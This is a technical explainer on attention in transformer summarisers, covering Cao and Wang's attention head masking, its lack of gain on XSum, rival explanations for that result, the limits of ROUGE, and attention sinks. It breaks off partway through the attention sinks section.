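# Attention-based explanation and the masking of unimportant tokens: when needed context is lost

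## Background: attention, masks and summarisation tests

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes information between the words of a text. For each word, the network computes a set of weights over the words around it. These weights are easy to draw as a heat map, and many people read the map as a record of which words the model used. Some methods also hide words judged unimportant, so that the model's attention goes to the rest. Cao and Wang (2021) tried this on news articles in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*. Summary scores rose on two datasets and stayed almost level on XSum, where each summary is one heavily reworded sentence. One proposed explanation for the XSum result is that the hidden words held context the summary needed.

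### How attention combines words

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, in which each vector had 512 numbers and the stack had six layers. The vector at a token's position, at any stage, is called its hidden state. Within a layer, an attention step mixes in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the first layer, the hidden state at the position of "bank" therefore also holds information from other words, perhaps "river" or "loan".

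To do the mixing, the model multiplies hidden states by learned matrices and obtains queries, keys and values. A query belongs to the position that is gathering information. Every position it can draw on has a key, which determines how well it matches the query, and a value vector, which is what it contributes. For one query q, with the keys stacked as the rows of a matrix K and the values as the rows of V, the output is

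$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + m\right)V$$

The product of q with each key gives one score per position, and d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Without the division by √d, long vectors would produce very large scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would slow down learning. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The mask, m, adds 0 to the scores of positions that should stay available and minus infinity to the scores of those that should not.

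A made-up case with three tokens shows the effect. Each value here is a single number, where a real model would have a vector.

| Token | Score | Weight | Score with mask | Weight with mask | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.731 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.269 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | −∞ | 0 | 10 |

Before masking, the output is 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 2 + 0.090 × 10, or about 2.06. Masking C reduces its weight to zero. The weights of A and B each grow by about a tenth, so that they sum to 1, and the output falls to about 1.27. C had only 9 percent of the attention but supplied 0.90 of the original 2.06 because its value was large. Softmax on its own never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a mask always removes some attention, however little.

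A layer runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by one more matrix. They reported that different heads clearly learn different tasks, some apparently related to grammar, and wrote that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

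### Models with an encoder and models without one

BART and PEGASUS, the summarisers in much of the research on this question, have two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the article, and each position can draw on every other. The decoder produces the summary one token at a time. A mask of minus infinity on later positions limits its self-attention to the summary so far. Its cross-attention takes queries from the summary and keys and values from the encoder's output, and is the only way the article reaches the summary. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) connected all twelve decoder layers of their large model to the encoder's final layer. Cross-attention in that model therefore weights hidden states in which twelve encoder layers have already mixed information from different positions.

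With 16 heads in each layer, BART computes 192 sets of cross-attention weights for every summary token. The large model that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe in *PEGASUS* has 16 layers of 16 heads, which makes 256 sets. A source word has no single attention value until these sets are combined. Ma, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization*, average the weights over heads and layers, then add them up across the summary tokens to get a total for each source token. The weights for each summary token sum to 1, so the attention mass on the article (the sum of the weights that fall on it) equals the length of the summary in tokens.

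In this literature, "mask" can also mean hiding text during pre-training. Lewis and colleagues replaced stretches of text with a placeholder and trained BART to restore them, and Zhang and colleagues trained their own model to do the same with whole sentences. Both procedures change the text that goes into the encoder, whereas a cross-attention mask lets the encoder process the full text and then hides certain positions from the decoder.

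Most large language models today are decoder-only. Lewis and colleagues describe a plain left-to-right language model as equivalent to BART's decoder without cross-attention. To get a summary from a decoder-only model, a user supplies the article followed by a prompt, such as the "TL;DR" example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The article, prompt and summary then form a single sequence. A summary token's attention is split among all three, so the total attention weight on the article can be well below 1.

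In such a model no position can attend to later ones, so the keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows. The software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache, which holds one key and one value per token for each layer (and, in the simplest design, for each head). The cache takes up a lot of memory for long texts, which gives engineers a practical reason to delete entries that seem unimportant. Deleting an entry has the same effect on every later token as setting its score to minus infinity.

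### Two sets of news summaries

The CNN/DailyMail dataset grew out of *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), a paper on reading comprehension. Both publishers add bullet points to their articles, and researchers later joined each article's bullets into one summary. Zhang and colleagues count 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. *Newsroom* (2018), a paper on a rival dataset, found that these summaries have a "strong bias toward extraction", meaning they tend to reuse the article's wording.

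Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum to get away from that. They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. A BBC article usually opens with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author, which has its own label on the web page. The researchers used that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the document. They named the task extreme summarisation, which means saying in one sentence what the article is about. In one example, the document opens with the deaths of a middle-aged man and a young girl on a beach south-west of Lisbon. The summary uses "a man and a child" and "a beach in Portugal".

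To measure rewording, Narayan and colleagues counted novel n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words that appear in the summary but not in the document.

| | CNN | DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per article | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Words per summary | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Sentences per summary | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Novel single words | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Novel word pairs | 54% | 54% | 83% |
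| Novel runs of three | 72% | 72% | 96% |
| Novel runs of four | 80% | 80% | 98% |

A much smaller recent count gave similar results for single words. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, took 50 articles from each dataset and found that 39 percent of the words in XSum summaries were new, compared with 17 percent in CNN/DailyMail summaries. The CNN/DailyMail summaries are close to the source only in relative terms, since more than half of their word pairs are new.

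XSum uses a news article's opening sentence as the summary and removes it from the source document. The journalist had no need to repeat that sentence's facts later in the article, so some of them are lost when it is removed. Maynez and colleagues note that XSum summaries often contain true information missing from the document. One refers to the 2016 London mayoral election, but the year doesn't appear in the article. Whichever source words are masked, a model can't get the year from them, so it has to rely on what it learned in training or guess.

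### What ROUGE measures

Nearly all the results on masking and summarisation are ROUGE scores, which compare a machine's summary with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual figure is an F1 score, normally multiplied by 100, which combines the share of the reference that appears in the summary with the share of the summary that appears in the reference.

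Suppose the reference summary is "police arrested two men". The false sentence "police arrested three men" scores 75 on ROUGE-1, 33 on ROUGE-2 and 75 on ROUGE-L, while "officers detained two people", a fair paraphrase, scores 25, 0 and 25. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) lists this sensitivity to paraphrase among the limitations of ROUGE.

Copying sentences from the article scores nearly as well as a trained model on CNN/DailyMail but much worse on XSum. A standard baseline copies the start of the article, three sentences for CNN/DailyMail and one for XSum. Lewis and colleagues report that this baseline gets a ROUGE-1 of 40.4 on CNN/DailyMail, against 44.2 for BART, and 16.3 on XSum, against 45.1 for BART. Narayan and colleagues also tried an oracle that uses the reference summary to pick the best-matching sentence in the article, which reached only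 29.8 on XSum.

ROUGE is a poor guide to whether a summary is true. In one example from Maynez and colleagues, an article reported that Zac Goldsmith had been selected as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A model's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, yet it scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, slightly above BART's average for the whole dataset. *GO FIGURE* (2020) compared ROUGE with human counts of factual errors in 250 machine-written XSum summaries. A good measure would fall steeply as errors increase, but the correlations were 0.07 for ROUGE-1, −0.10 for ROUGE-2 and 0.07 for ROUGE-L, none distinguishable from zero.

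The choice of reference summary also adds noise to the scores, and both datasets supply just one per article. *References Matter* (2025) used a set of CNN/DailyMail articles with eleven human summaries each. A human summary scored against the others averaged only 28.5 on ROUGE-L, and swapping one reference for another often changed which system scored higher. The datasets' own references may not be very good targets either. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites an earlier study in which they averaged 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for summaries by large language models. ROUGE still appears in 79 percent of the recent summarisation papers that *References Matter* surveyed.

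A lack of improvement in ROUGE is therefore hard to interpret. The content of the summaries may be no better, or it may be better but expressed in words that don't appear in the single reference, which is a greater risk on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

People often take a high attention weight to show what the model used. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders in Natural Language Inference*, say more cautiously that a word's weight is "presumably proportional to the word's relevance regarding the decision". They trace this interpretation to early work on machine translation, which used heat maps to show the source words behind each translated word. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still lists attention weights among the methods for scoring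 the importance of input tokens, alongside methods that delete a token and measure the change in the output.

Whether the claim holds depends on what an explanation is supposed to do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output, from plausibility, or how much it convinces people. Sun keeps the distinction and adds utility, the help an explanation gives a user with some task. Research on summaries also uses "faithful" in a separate sense, for a summary that its source document supports.

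Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions. The explanations would be useful, and often plausible, but would reveal nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

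Attention weights can also fail on plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another and found that its weights only loosely matched the words that human annotators had highlighted as the reason. Their model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, so the result may not carry over to BART. The result also doesn't settle whether the weights are faithful, since a model can rely on words that no person would pick. Researchers have argued over that question since 2019.

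According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a heat map usually rests on an assumption they call linearity, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently. Hiding many low-weight words at once depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If ten words in an XSum article of average length (431 words) take 60 percent of a head's attention, the other 421 share the remaining 40 percent, with less than a tenth of a percent each on average.

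Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. They do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose something. For example, a heat map might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but misleading for question answering.

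## Attention head masking and its missing gain on extreme summaries

Cao and Wang built on earlier work with summarisers that copied too much. A common design in 2018 was the pointer-generator, a recurrent network that either generates each word of a summary from a fixed vocabulary or copies it from the article, using its attention weights as the copying probabilities. In *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018) found that more than half of the words such a model copied on CNN/DailyMail belonged to runs of over ten words, compared with a tenth of the copied words in the human-written summaries.

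### Masking the copy mechanism

Gehrmann and colleagues added a second model, a content selector, which estimates how likely each article word is to appear in the summary. Nobody had labelled articles this way, so they made labels by matching each training article with its summary. They labelled an article word as selected if it was part of the longest run of words that the two texts shared at that point. The trained selector found over 60 percent of the labelled words, and over half of the words it picked were correct. During summarisation, they set the copying probability to zero for every word whose selector estimate was below a cut-off, and rescaled the rest.

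In one example, an article about Angela Merkel's Easter holiday, the unmasked model copied a sentence that gave her husband's name and profession. With the mask, the model left both out and still produced a fluent sentence. Masking raised ROUGE-1 from 39.12 to 41.22 on CNN/DailyMail and from 45.13 to 47.38 on New York Times articles with summaries written by library scientists. It also brought the model's summaries closer to the article's wording. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of summary words that were not in the article fell from 2.2 percent to 0.5 percent, compared with 14.8 percent in the human summaries.

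This mask affected only copying. The encoder still processed the whole article, and the model could still generate a masked word from its vocabulary. When Gehrmann and colleagues trained summarisers on the selected words alone, performance fell drastically, and they concluded that the system "requires access to the full source document". Applying the mask during training didn't help either. The best of three variants scored 38.45 on ROUGE-1, compared with 39.12 for the ordinary model. Gehrmann and colleagues did not test on XSum.

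### Masks inside BART's cross-attention

BART has no separate copying mechanism, so Cao and Wang put the mask into cross-attention itself. A masked token then contributes nothing to the output of a head that uses the mask, which restricts the model more than a ban on copying. They applied the mask to only some of the heads.

They first labeled the article words, much as Gehrmann and colleagues had. For each training pair, they repeatedly looked for the longest common subsequence of the article and summary, the kind of match ROUGE-L uses. They counted the matched article words as salient and the rest as unimportant. These labels are sparse. About 15 of the 23 words in an average XSum summary also occur in the article. If each of them matches one article word, perfect labels would hide more than 96 percent of a 431-word article from the masked heads.

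There is no reference summary at test time, so a tagger predicts the labels. Cao and Wang trained a two-layer network on top of RoBERTa, a pre-trained text encoder whose parameters they kept fixed. The tagger gives each token a probability of being salient, and a cut-off turns these probabilities into a yes-or-no mask. They tuned the cut-off for each dataset, to 0.20 for CNN/DailyMail, 0.24 for the New York Times and 0.18 for XSum. The tagger does not use BART's attention weights. An "unimportant" token is one that the tagger rates as unlikely to match the summary's wording, and BART may give it a high or low attention weight.

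To choose the heads, Cao and Wang first ranked them with ideal masks, which they made from the reference summaries of 1,000 validation articles. They applied the ideal mask to one head at a time and compared the resulting ROUGE score with the score under uniform attention, which gives every article token equal weight. The top decoder layer benefited most on all three datasets. The effect of masking a whole layer also differed from the sum of the effects of masking each head alone, so the heads do not seem to select content independently.

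Cao and Wang then switched to the tagger's masks, added heads four at a time in order of rank and kept the combination with the highest ROUGE. This was all 16 heads in layer 1 for CNN/DailyMail, and 12 of the 16 heads in layer 3 for both the New York Times and XSum. Oddly, the search ended near the bottom of the decoder, although ideal masks had worked best at the top, and they do not explain why. The tagger's errors may do more damage at the top, where Cao and Wang found that heads mostly attend to words BART is about to copy, but this is a guess.

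The mask applies only while BART generates a summary and doesn't change BART's parameters. On XSum, it hides each token the tagger rejects from 12 cross-attention heads, while the other 180 can still attend to it.

| Dataset | BART (ROUGE-1/2/L) | BART with masking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.19 / 21.20 / 40.98 | 45.54 / 22.24 / 42.44 | +1.35 / +1.04 / +1.46 |
| New York Times | 53.00 / 36.31 / 48.90 | 53.52 / 36.69 / 49.24 | +0.52 / +0.38 / +0.34 |
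| XSum | 45.36 / 22.30 / 37.11 | 45.35 / 22.31 / 37.15 | −0.01 / +0.01 / +0.04 |

All three gains on CNN/DailyMail passed Cao and Wang's significance test, but on the New York Times only the ROUGE-1 gain did. Cao and Wang write that masking "consistently outperforms" plain BART on all three datasets, which the XSum figures don't support. Even the most helpful combination of heads found in a search on validation articles brought practically no gain on the XSum test set.

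Cao and Wang attribute the differences between datasets to abstractiveness, and suggest that masking is more effective when summaries reuse more of the article's wording.

Three fluent English speakers also compared 50 pairs of summaries. They rated the masked version as more informative in 36.0 percent of cases and the unmasked version in 19.3 percent, with ties in the rest. They rated 82.7 percent of cases a tie on whether the summary correctly reflected the article. Agreement between the raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.30 for informativeness and 0.47 for correctness. Cao and Wang don't say which dataset the pairs came from, so we can't tell from the ratings whether masking improved XSum summaries in some way that ROUGE didn't measure.

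Masking helped most where the summariser had little relevant training. With masks, BART trained on 30,000 CNN/DailyMail examples beat unmasked BART trained on all 287,188. When Cao and Wang trained BART on CNN/DailyMail and tested it on New York Times articles, masks from a tagger trained on 10,000 New York Times examples raised its ROUGE-1 score from 31.11 to 34.98. The gain seems to depend on how much the tagger can add to what the summariser has already learned about choosing content.

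### The same masks on PEGASUS

Ma and colleagues treated masking as a competitor to their own method. Their method changes beam search, the procedure that keeps several candidate summaries while the model writes. It predicts the total attention each article token should receive and penalises candidates that give any token more than that.

For BART, they reprinted Cao and Wang's scores next to a baseline of their own. On XSum, the unmasked baseline had ROUGE-1/ROUGE-2/ROUGE-L scores of 45.38/22.32/37.15, and the masked scores were 45.35/22.31/37.15. They write that masking does "fail completely" on XSum, but here the phrase means that masking brought no gain. The summaries did not get measurably worse, since the scores differ by at most 0.03.

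The other methods in the comparison also barely raised XSum scores. A penalty on repeated words changed ROUGE-1 by 0.02. Ma and colleagues' proposed method raised it by 0.19 on XSum, compared with 1.01 on CNN/DailyMail.

They then took the head combinations that Cao and Wang had chosen on BART for CNN/DailyMail and XSum and applied them to PEGASUS on eight datasets.

| Dataset | Material | Average reference length (tokens) | Change in ROUGE-L with masking |
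|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BBC news | 26 | −0.31 |
| Reddit TIFU | social media posts | 26 | −0.16 |
| WikiHow | how-to articles | 71 | +0.10 |
| arXiv | scientific papers | 191 | +0.21 |
| BillSum | US legislation | 177 | +0.23 |
| Multi-News | groups of news articles | 233 | +0.34 |
| PubMed | scientific papers | 215 | +0.35 |
| Newsroom | news from 38 publishers | 34 | +1.24 |

The losses are small. Masking lowered PEGASUS's score on XSum from 39.33 to about 39.02. Ma and colleagues give no significance test for these changes. Cao and Wang's gain of 0.34 in ROUGE-L on the New York Times was not significant in their own test, even with 32,703 test articles. A loss of 0.31 or 0.16 could therefore be noise, and so could most of the gains. Newsroom is the only dataset with a large change.

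Even so, the ordering looks meaningful. *GSum*, a guided summarisation paper discussed below, describes the top three datasets in the table as abstractive (XSum and Reddit) or as requiring a high level of abstraction (WikiHow). Short summaries alone don't explain the losses, since Newsroom's are nearly as short as XSum's. The pattern fits Cao and Wang's view that masking works better where summaries stay close to the source.

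### The argument from lost context

Ma and colleagues give a different reason for the XSum result. Their two-sentence argument has the following steps.

1. Masking hides supposedly unimportant tokens from some attention heads.
2. Those tokens hold context that the salient tokens need, so hiding them loses information.
3. XSum belongs to the "tasks that require contextual information of the whole source".
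4. Masking is therefore unstable, and it could be ineffective on XSum.

The first step is true by construction, but the restriction on XSum is mild because only 12 of 192 heads are masked. Content the tagger rejects can still reach the summary through the other heads in layer 3 and the eleven other layers.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is less clear than it looks. If "context of salient tokens" means the surrounding words that give a salient word its sense, masking those words doesn't remove that context, because the salient word's hidden state already reflects it. Masking loses information only if the masked positions hold something useful that is missing from the visible ones or hard to get there. Cao and Wang's analysis offers some support for this possibility. They found that the lower decoder layers often attend to the first token of the article and to salient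 words that BART is not about to write, and they suggest that these layers gather context. The masked heads on XSum are in layer 3. Yet on CNN/DailyMail the masks covered every head in layer 1, and ROUGE-1 rose by 1.35. Any context that BART lost there was either unnecessary or less useful than the improvement in focus.

For the third step, Ma and colleagues could cite Narayan and colleagues, who built XSum and write that its summaries draw on "information interspersed in various parts of the document". Narayan and colleagues illustrate this with an example. Human annotators' labels of the sentences behind each summary are a more direct check, and a later section examines them.

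The conclusion also fits the BART result poorly. Masking is supposed to help by focusing the model on salient words and, on XSum, to hurt by removing context. These two effects would have to cancel almost exactly to produce changes of −0.01, +0.01 and +0.04. It is simpler to suppose that both were close to zero. The losses on PEGASUS fit the argument better, since the harm there would outweigh the benefit, but they are too small to be strong evidence.

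The gains on Multi-News, PubMed and arXiv are a further difficulty for this explanation. Summaries in these datasets run to about 200 tokens or more and condense several news articles or a whole scientific paper. If masking were harmful when a summary depends on a broad stretch of source text, it should have hurt performance here too. Ma and colleagues could reply that each sentence of a long summary draws on only one or two passages, whereas an XSum summary has to fuse the whole article into a single sentence. That distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to sentences that combine scattered information, and long-source summaries may contain plenty of those as well.

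Ma and colleagues proposed this explanation without testing it. They did not, for example, unmask the tokens near a salient word to see whether the score recovered. In an appendix, they advise against combining masking with their own method, partly because the loss of context "will negatively affect" the result, but they report no experiment on that either. They are more careful in the main text, where they say only that masking "could be" ineffective on such tasks.

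### Rival explanations

Some of the PEGASUS result may come from transferring heads between models. PEGASUS has 16 decoder layers to BART's 12 and was trained separately, so a head in layer 3 of one model has no connection to the head with the same number in the other. Even within BART, Cao and Wang found that a head's effect varied between datasets. Ma and colleagues also don't say which of the two combinations they used on which dataset. Transfer can't fully explain the result, because six datasets gained with transferred heads, and it doesn't apply to BART, whose heads Cao and Wang chose on XSum itself.

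A weaker tagger on XSum could explain the BART result. Cao and Wang report that the tagger's selections reached a ROUGE-1 of 43.70 on CNN/DailyMail and 44.10 on the New York Times but only 31.56 on XSum. Saito, Nishida and colleagues (2020), in *Abstractive Summarization with Combination of Pre-trained Sequence-to-Sequence and Saliency Models*, found a wider gap with their own selector, whose top-ranked words scored 46.72 on CNN/DailyMail and 24.28 on XSum. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since more than a third of the words in an XSum summary aren't in the article. But a tagger that often picks the wrong words will also hide the right ones, so masking could easily hurt the summary as much as it helps.

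The labels may be at fault. In the example from Narayan and colleagues about the deaths on a beach near Lisbon, the summary has "child", "killed", "aircraft" and "Portugal" where the article has "girl", "died", "plane" and "Lisbon". A longest common subsequence matches only identical words, so it would label none of those four article words as salient, and a tagger that reproduced the labels perfectly would hide all four from the masked heads. Saito and colleagues blame labels of this sort for their own weaker results on XSum. Ma and colleagues themselves list the dependence on common subsequences as a main limitation of masking, though they have translation in mind, where the two texts may share no words.

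Bad labels and lost context are easy to confuse because in both cases the mask removes something the summary needs. Bad labels make the mask remove "girl" and "Lisbon", which express the summary's content in other words, and better labels would keep them visible. If Ma and colleagues are right, masking would still do harm even with correct labels, because words that don't belong in the summary would hold context for the words that do.

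Hints about salience may also be of little help on XSum, whether or not anything is hidden. *GSum* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gave the summariser a list of important sentences as a second input. The decoder attends first to these sentences and then to the whole article, so it keeps access to everything. With BART on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.66 to 45.94, about as much as with masking. The guidance brought no improvement on abstractive datasets where the baseline was already strong, and the paper names two, Reddit and XSum. Masking lowered PEGASUS's scores on the same two datasets. Because guidance brought no gain there even with the full article available, a missing gain is weak evidence that masking lost any context.

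Saito and colleagues tried nine ways of combining BART with a salience model on both datasets, and three are directly relevant here. One puts the selected words in front of the article and hides nothing. Another multiplies every cross-attention weight in the decoder by the token's predicted salience and then rescales the weights, which amounts to a soft mask on all heads. The most restrictive removes the unselected sentences before the encoder processes the text.

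| | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-1 | XSum ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 43.79 | 45.10 |
| Selected words added to the input | 45.74 (+1.95) | 45.42 (+0.32) |
| Attention weights scaled by salience | 44.93 (+1.14) | 45.37 (+0.27) |
| Unselected sentences removed | 44.62 (+0.83) | 41.03 (−4.07) |

The first variant's results agree with *GSum*. With the entire article available, the same kind of hint helped about a sixth as much on XSum as on CNN/DailyMail. The soft mask provides some evidence against the argument that masking loses needed context. It reduced the weight of low-salience tokens in every head, whereas Cao and Wang's mask affected 12 heads, and ROUGE-1 on XSum still rose slightly. However, Saito and colleagues trained BART with the scaling in place, so the model could adapt to it, and scaling doesn't necessarily reduce any weight to zero.

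The last row is the best evidence in favour of Ma and colleagues. Removing sentences cut the score by four points on XSum and not at all on CNN/DailyMail, as one would expect if XSum summaries depend on more of the article. The XSum drop is also far larger than the 0.01 change from masking. But removal also deletes the sentences from the encoder's input, so the remaining words lose context that a cross-attention mask would preserve. The selector is also poor on XSum, so it may have deleted sentences with the main content. Saito and colleagues note that this variant "sometimes drops important information", which could refer to the lost context or to the main content itself.

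A later method, from *Salience Allocation as Guidance for Abstractive Summarization* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2022), avoids hard selection. Wang and colleagues argue that strictly selecting sentences can lose information when too many are important and mislead the model when too few are. They sort sentences into three grades of salience and add a learned vector for the grade to each token's key, leaving its value vector unchanged. The model learns how much the grade should shift its attention, and every token stays available. On CNN/DailyMail this raised BART's ROUGE-1 from 44.21 to 46.27, more than masking achieved. On validation articles, the score was 45.94 with two grades and 46.38 with three, so a yes-or-no label seems to discard useful information even on a dataset that suits it. Wang and colleagues tested the method on CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom but not on XSum, where the comparison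 would have been most informative.

Cao and Wang's ideal masks remove the tagger's errors, and they raised ROUGE on XSum, as they did elsewhere. This gain does not show that the tagger is to blame, because Cao and Wang measured it against uniform attention, and BART does not normally spread its attention evenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that BART scores 45 unmasked, 43 with uniform attention and 44.5 with an ideal mask. The ideal mask then has a benefit of 1.5 by their measure, even though it lowers BART's normal score by half a point.

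It would be more useful to compare ideal masks with unmasked BART on XSum. A clear gain would suggest that the tagger is at fault, though ideal masks leak information from the reference summary, which inflates the method's results. No gain would rule out the tagger as the cause, but bad labels and lost context would both remain possible, because the ideal masks come from the same word matching. Separating those two would require labels that mark "girl" as the source of "child".

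## Low weight, low salience and low effect: three meanings of "unimportant"

When Cao and Wang or Ma and colleagues call a masked token "unimportant", they mean the tagger did not mark it as salient. Someone reading an attention heat map would use the word for tokens that get little attention, and an engineer shortening the input would use it for tokens whose removal leaves the output unchanged. A token can be unimportant in one of these senses and important in the others, so evidence that it is unimportant in one sense doesn't show that it is unimportant in another.

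### Three definitions

Let α_j be the attention weight that the current summary token gives to source token j in one head. Token j has low weight in that head if α_j is below some cut-off, but it may have a high weight in another head, or in the same head for the next summary token. To call a token low-weight for a whole summary, we have to combine its weights across heads and summary tokens.

Salience is the yes-or-no label that comes from word matching or, for new articles, from the tagger. It doesn't depend on the summariser, so the labels are the same for every head, layer and summary token, and wouldn't change if PEGASUS replaced BART.

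Effect concerns the output. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next summary token given the full article, and let p₋ⱼ be its probabilities after the removal of token j. The effect of j is the distance between the two:

$$\text{effect}(j) = D(p,\; p_{-j})$$

This leaves open the choice of distance D and the method of removal. D could be as simple as the drop in the probability of the word the model was going to write. The token could be deleted from the text, replaced with another token or masked in some heads. The effects of removing individual tokens also don't add up. If an article mentions twice that a strike is over, deleting either mention alone may change nothing, even though deleting both removes the fact.

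An invented example shows all three scores for one sentence. A local news article contains the sentence "The council will not close the library," and its reference summary is "Council keeps library open". The model has written "Council" and gives "keeps" a probability of 0.70 as the next word. The weights come from one cross-attention head, and the last column shows how much deleting each token from the article lowers the probability of "keeps".

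| Token | Attention weight | Salient? | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | no | 0.00 |
| council | 0.12 | yes | 0.02 |
| will | 0.02 | no | 0.01 |
| not | 0.03 | no | 0.55 |
| close | 0.10 | no | 0.35 |
| the | 0.01 | no | 0.00 |
| library | 0.11 | yes | 0.08 |
| full stop | 0.60 | no | 0.01 |

The full stop gets most of the attention, although the model's prediction hardly depends on it. "Council" is salient and has the second-highest weight, but deleting it makes little difference at this step because the summary already contains the word. "Not" has a weight of 0.03 and no salience label, but deleting it makes the text say that the library is closing, and the probability of "keeps" drops from 0.70 to 0.15.

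A salience mask would leave only "council" and "library" visible. Masking every token with a weight below 0.05 would leave those two words, "close" and the full stop. Both masks would hide "not", the token with the largest effect. Masking "not" could still have an effect much smaller than 0.55, because that figure is for deleting the word before the encoder runs. A cross-attention mask is applied after the encoder runs, when the hidden state at "close" may already reflect the negation.

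### Where BART's attention goes

The heavy weight on the full stop is realistic. When Ma and colleagues plotted the total attention on each source token in BART, they found that most of it went to the start token and to full stops. Most of the rest was spread unevenly over words that appear in both the article and the summary. They warn against equating a token's total attention with its importance.

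One of their examples suggests that punctuation receives attention that has no matching token to go to. When they changed a number in a reference summary so that it contradicted the article, most of the attention that had gone to the correct number moved to special tokens and punctuation.

Head masking may remove much more attention than the usual picture suggests, in which it moves a little attention from words that hardly matter to words that do. Cao and Wang's definition of the mask makes no exception for the start token or full stops. An XSum summary is one sentence, so it has only one full stop to match against all those in the article. If the tagger follows the labels, the mask will hide nearly every full stop and probably the start token too. In a head with the typical pattern, these tokens have the highest weights, so the mask would remove more than half of the head's attention. However,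 the typical pattern comes from Ma and colleagues' average over all 192 heads, and the 12 that Cao and Wang masked on XSum may not follow it.

Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measure cross-attention in another encoder-decoder model, a translation system with 600 million parameters. They had it translate 1,000 English sentences into each of four African languages and added up the cross-attention over all layers, heads and steps. Special tokens, chiefly the marker at the end of the source sentence, received 78 to 87 percent. Ordinary words and word pieces received 9 to 17 percent. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, they received 17 to 20 percent. Mutisya and Mugane therefore drop the special tokens, language tags and punctuation, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1 before interpreting them.

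Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, had already done something similar for summarisers. They studied BART and PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail and XSum to find out what the models attend to when they predict the next word with high confidence. Attention to periods and end-of-sentence markers obscured the pattern. Xu and colleagues therefore summed the cross-attention over all heads and layers, then counted the summary steps at which each source token passed a threshold. They discarded the 5 percent of source tokens with the highest counts, reasoning that a token that gets attention at almost every step has little to do with any particular step. The idea comes from search engines, which give little weight to words that appear in most documents.

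The remaining attention was informative. When the model was confident, this attention focused on a few source tokens, including copies of the word the model had just generated and the word it was about to generate. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may use the previous word to locate its position in the article and then copy the next one.

Xu and colleagues call the discarded tokens "low-information", but these tokens have high attention, so a filter that removes low-weight tokens would keep them all. Their rule can also discard content words, such as the name of an article's main character, which might pass the threshold at many steps. They dropped the tokens only from their analysis, while the model went on using them, so the result doesn't measure the tokens' effect.

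### Attention sinks

Researchers call a token an attention sink if it attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run decoder-only models on endless text with limited memory. The obvious method, keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, failed as soon as the first few tokens of the text dropped out of the cache.

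Xiao and colleagues measured the failure with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60. The model needed some tokens in those positions, but their content hardly mattered, so the measured effect of removing them depends on whether they are deleted or replaced.

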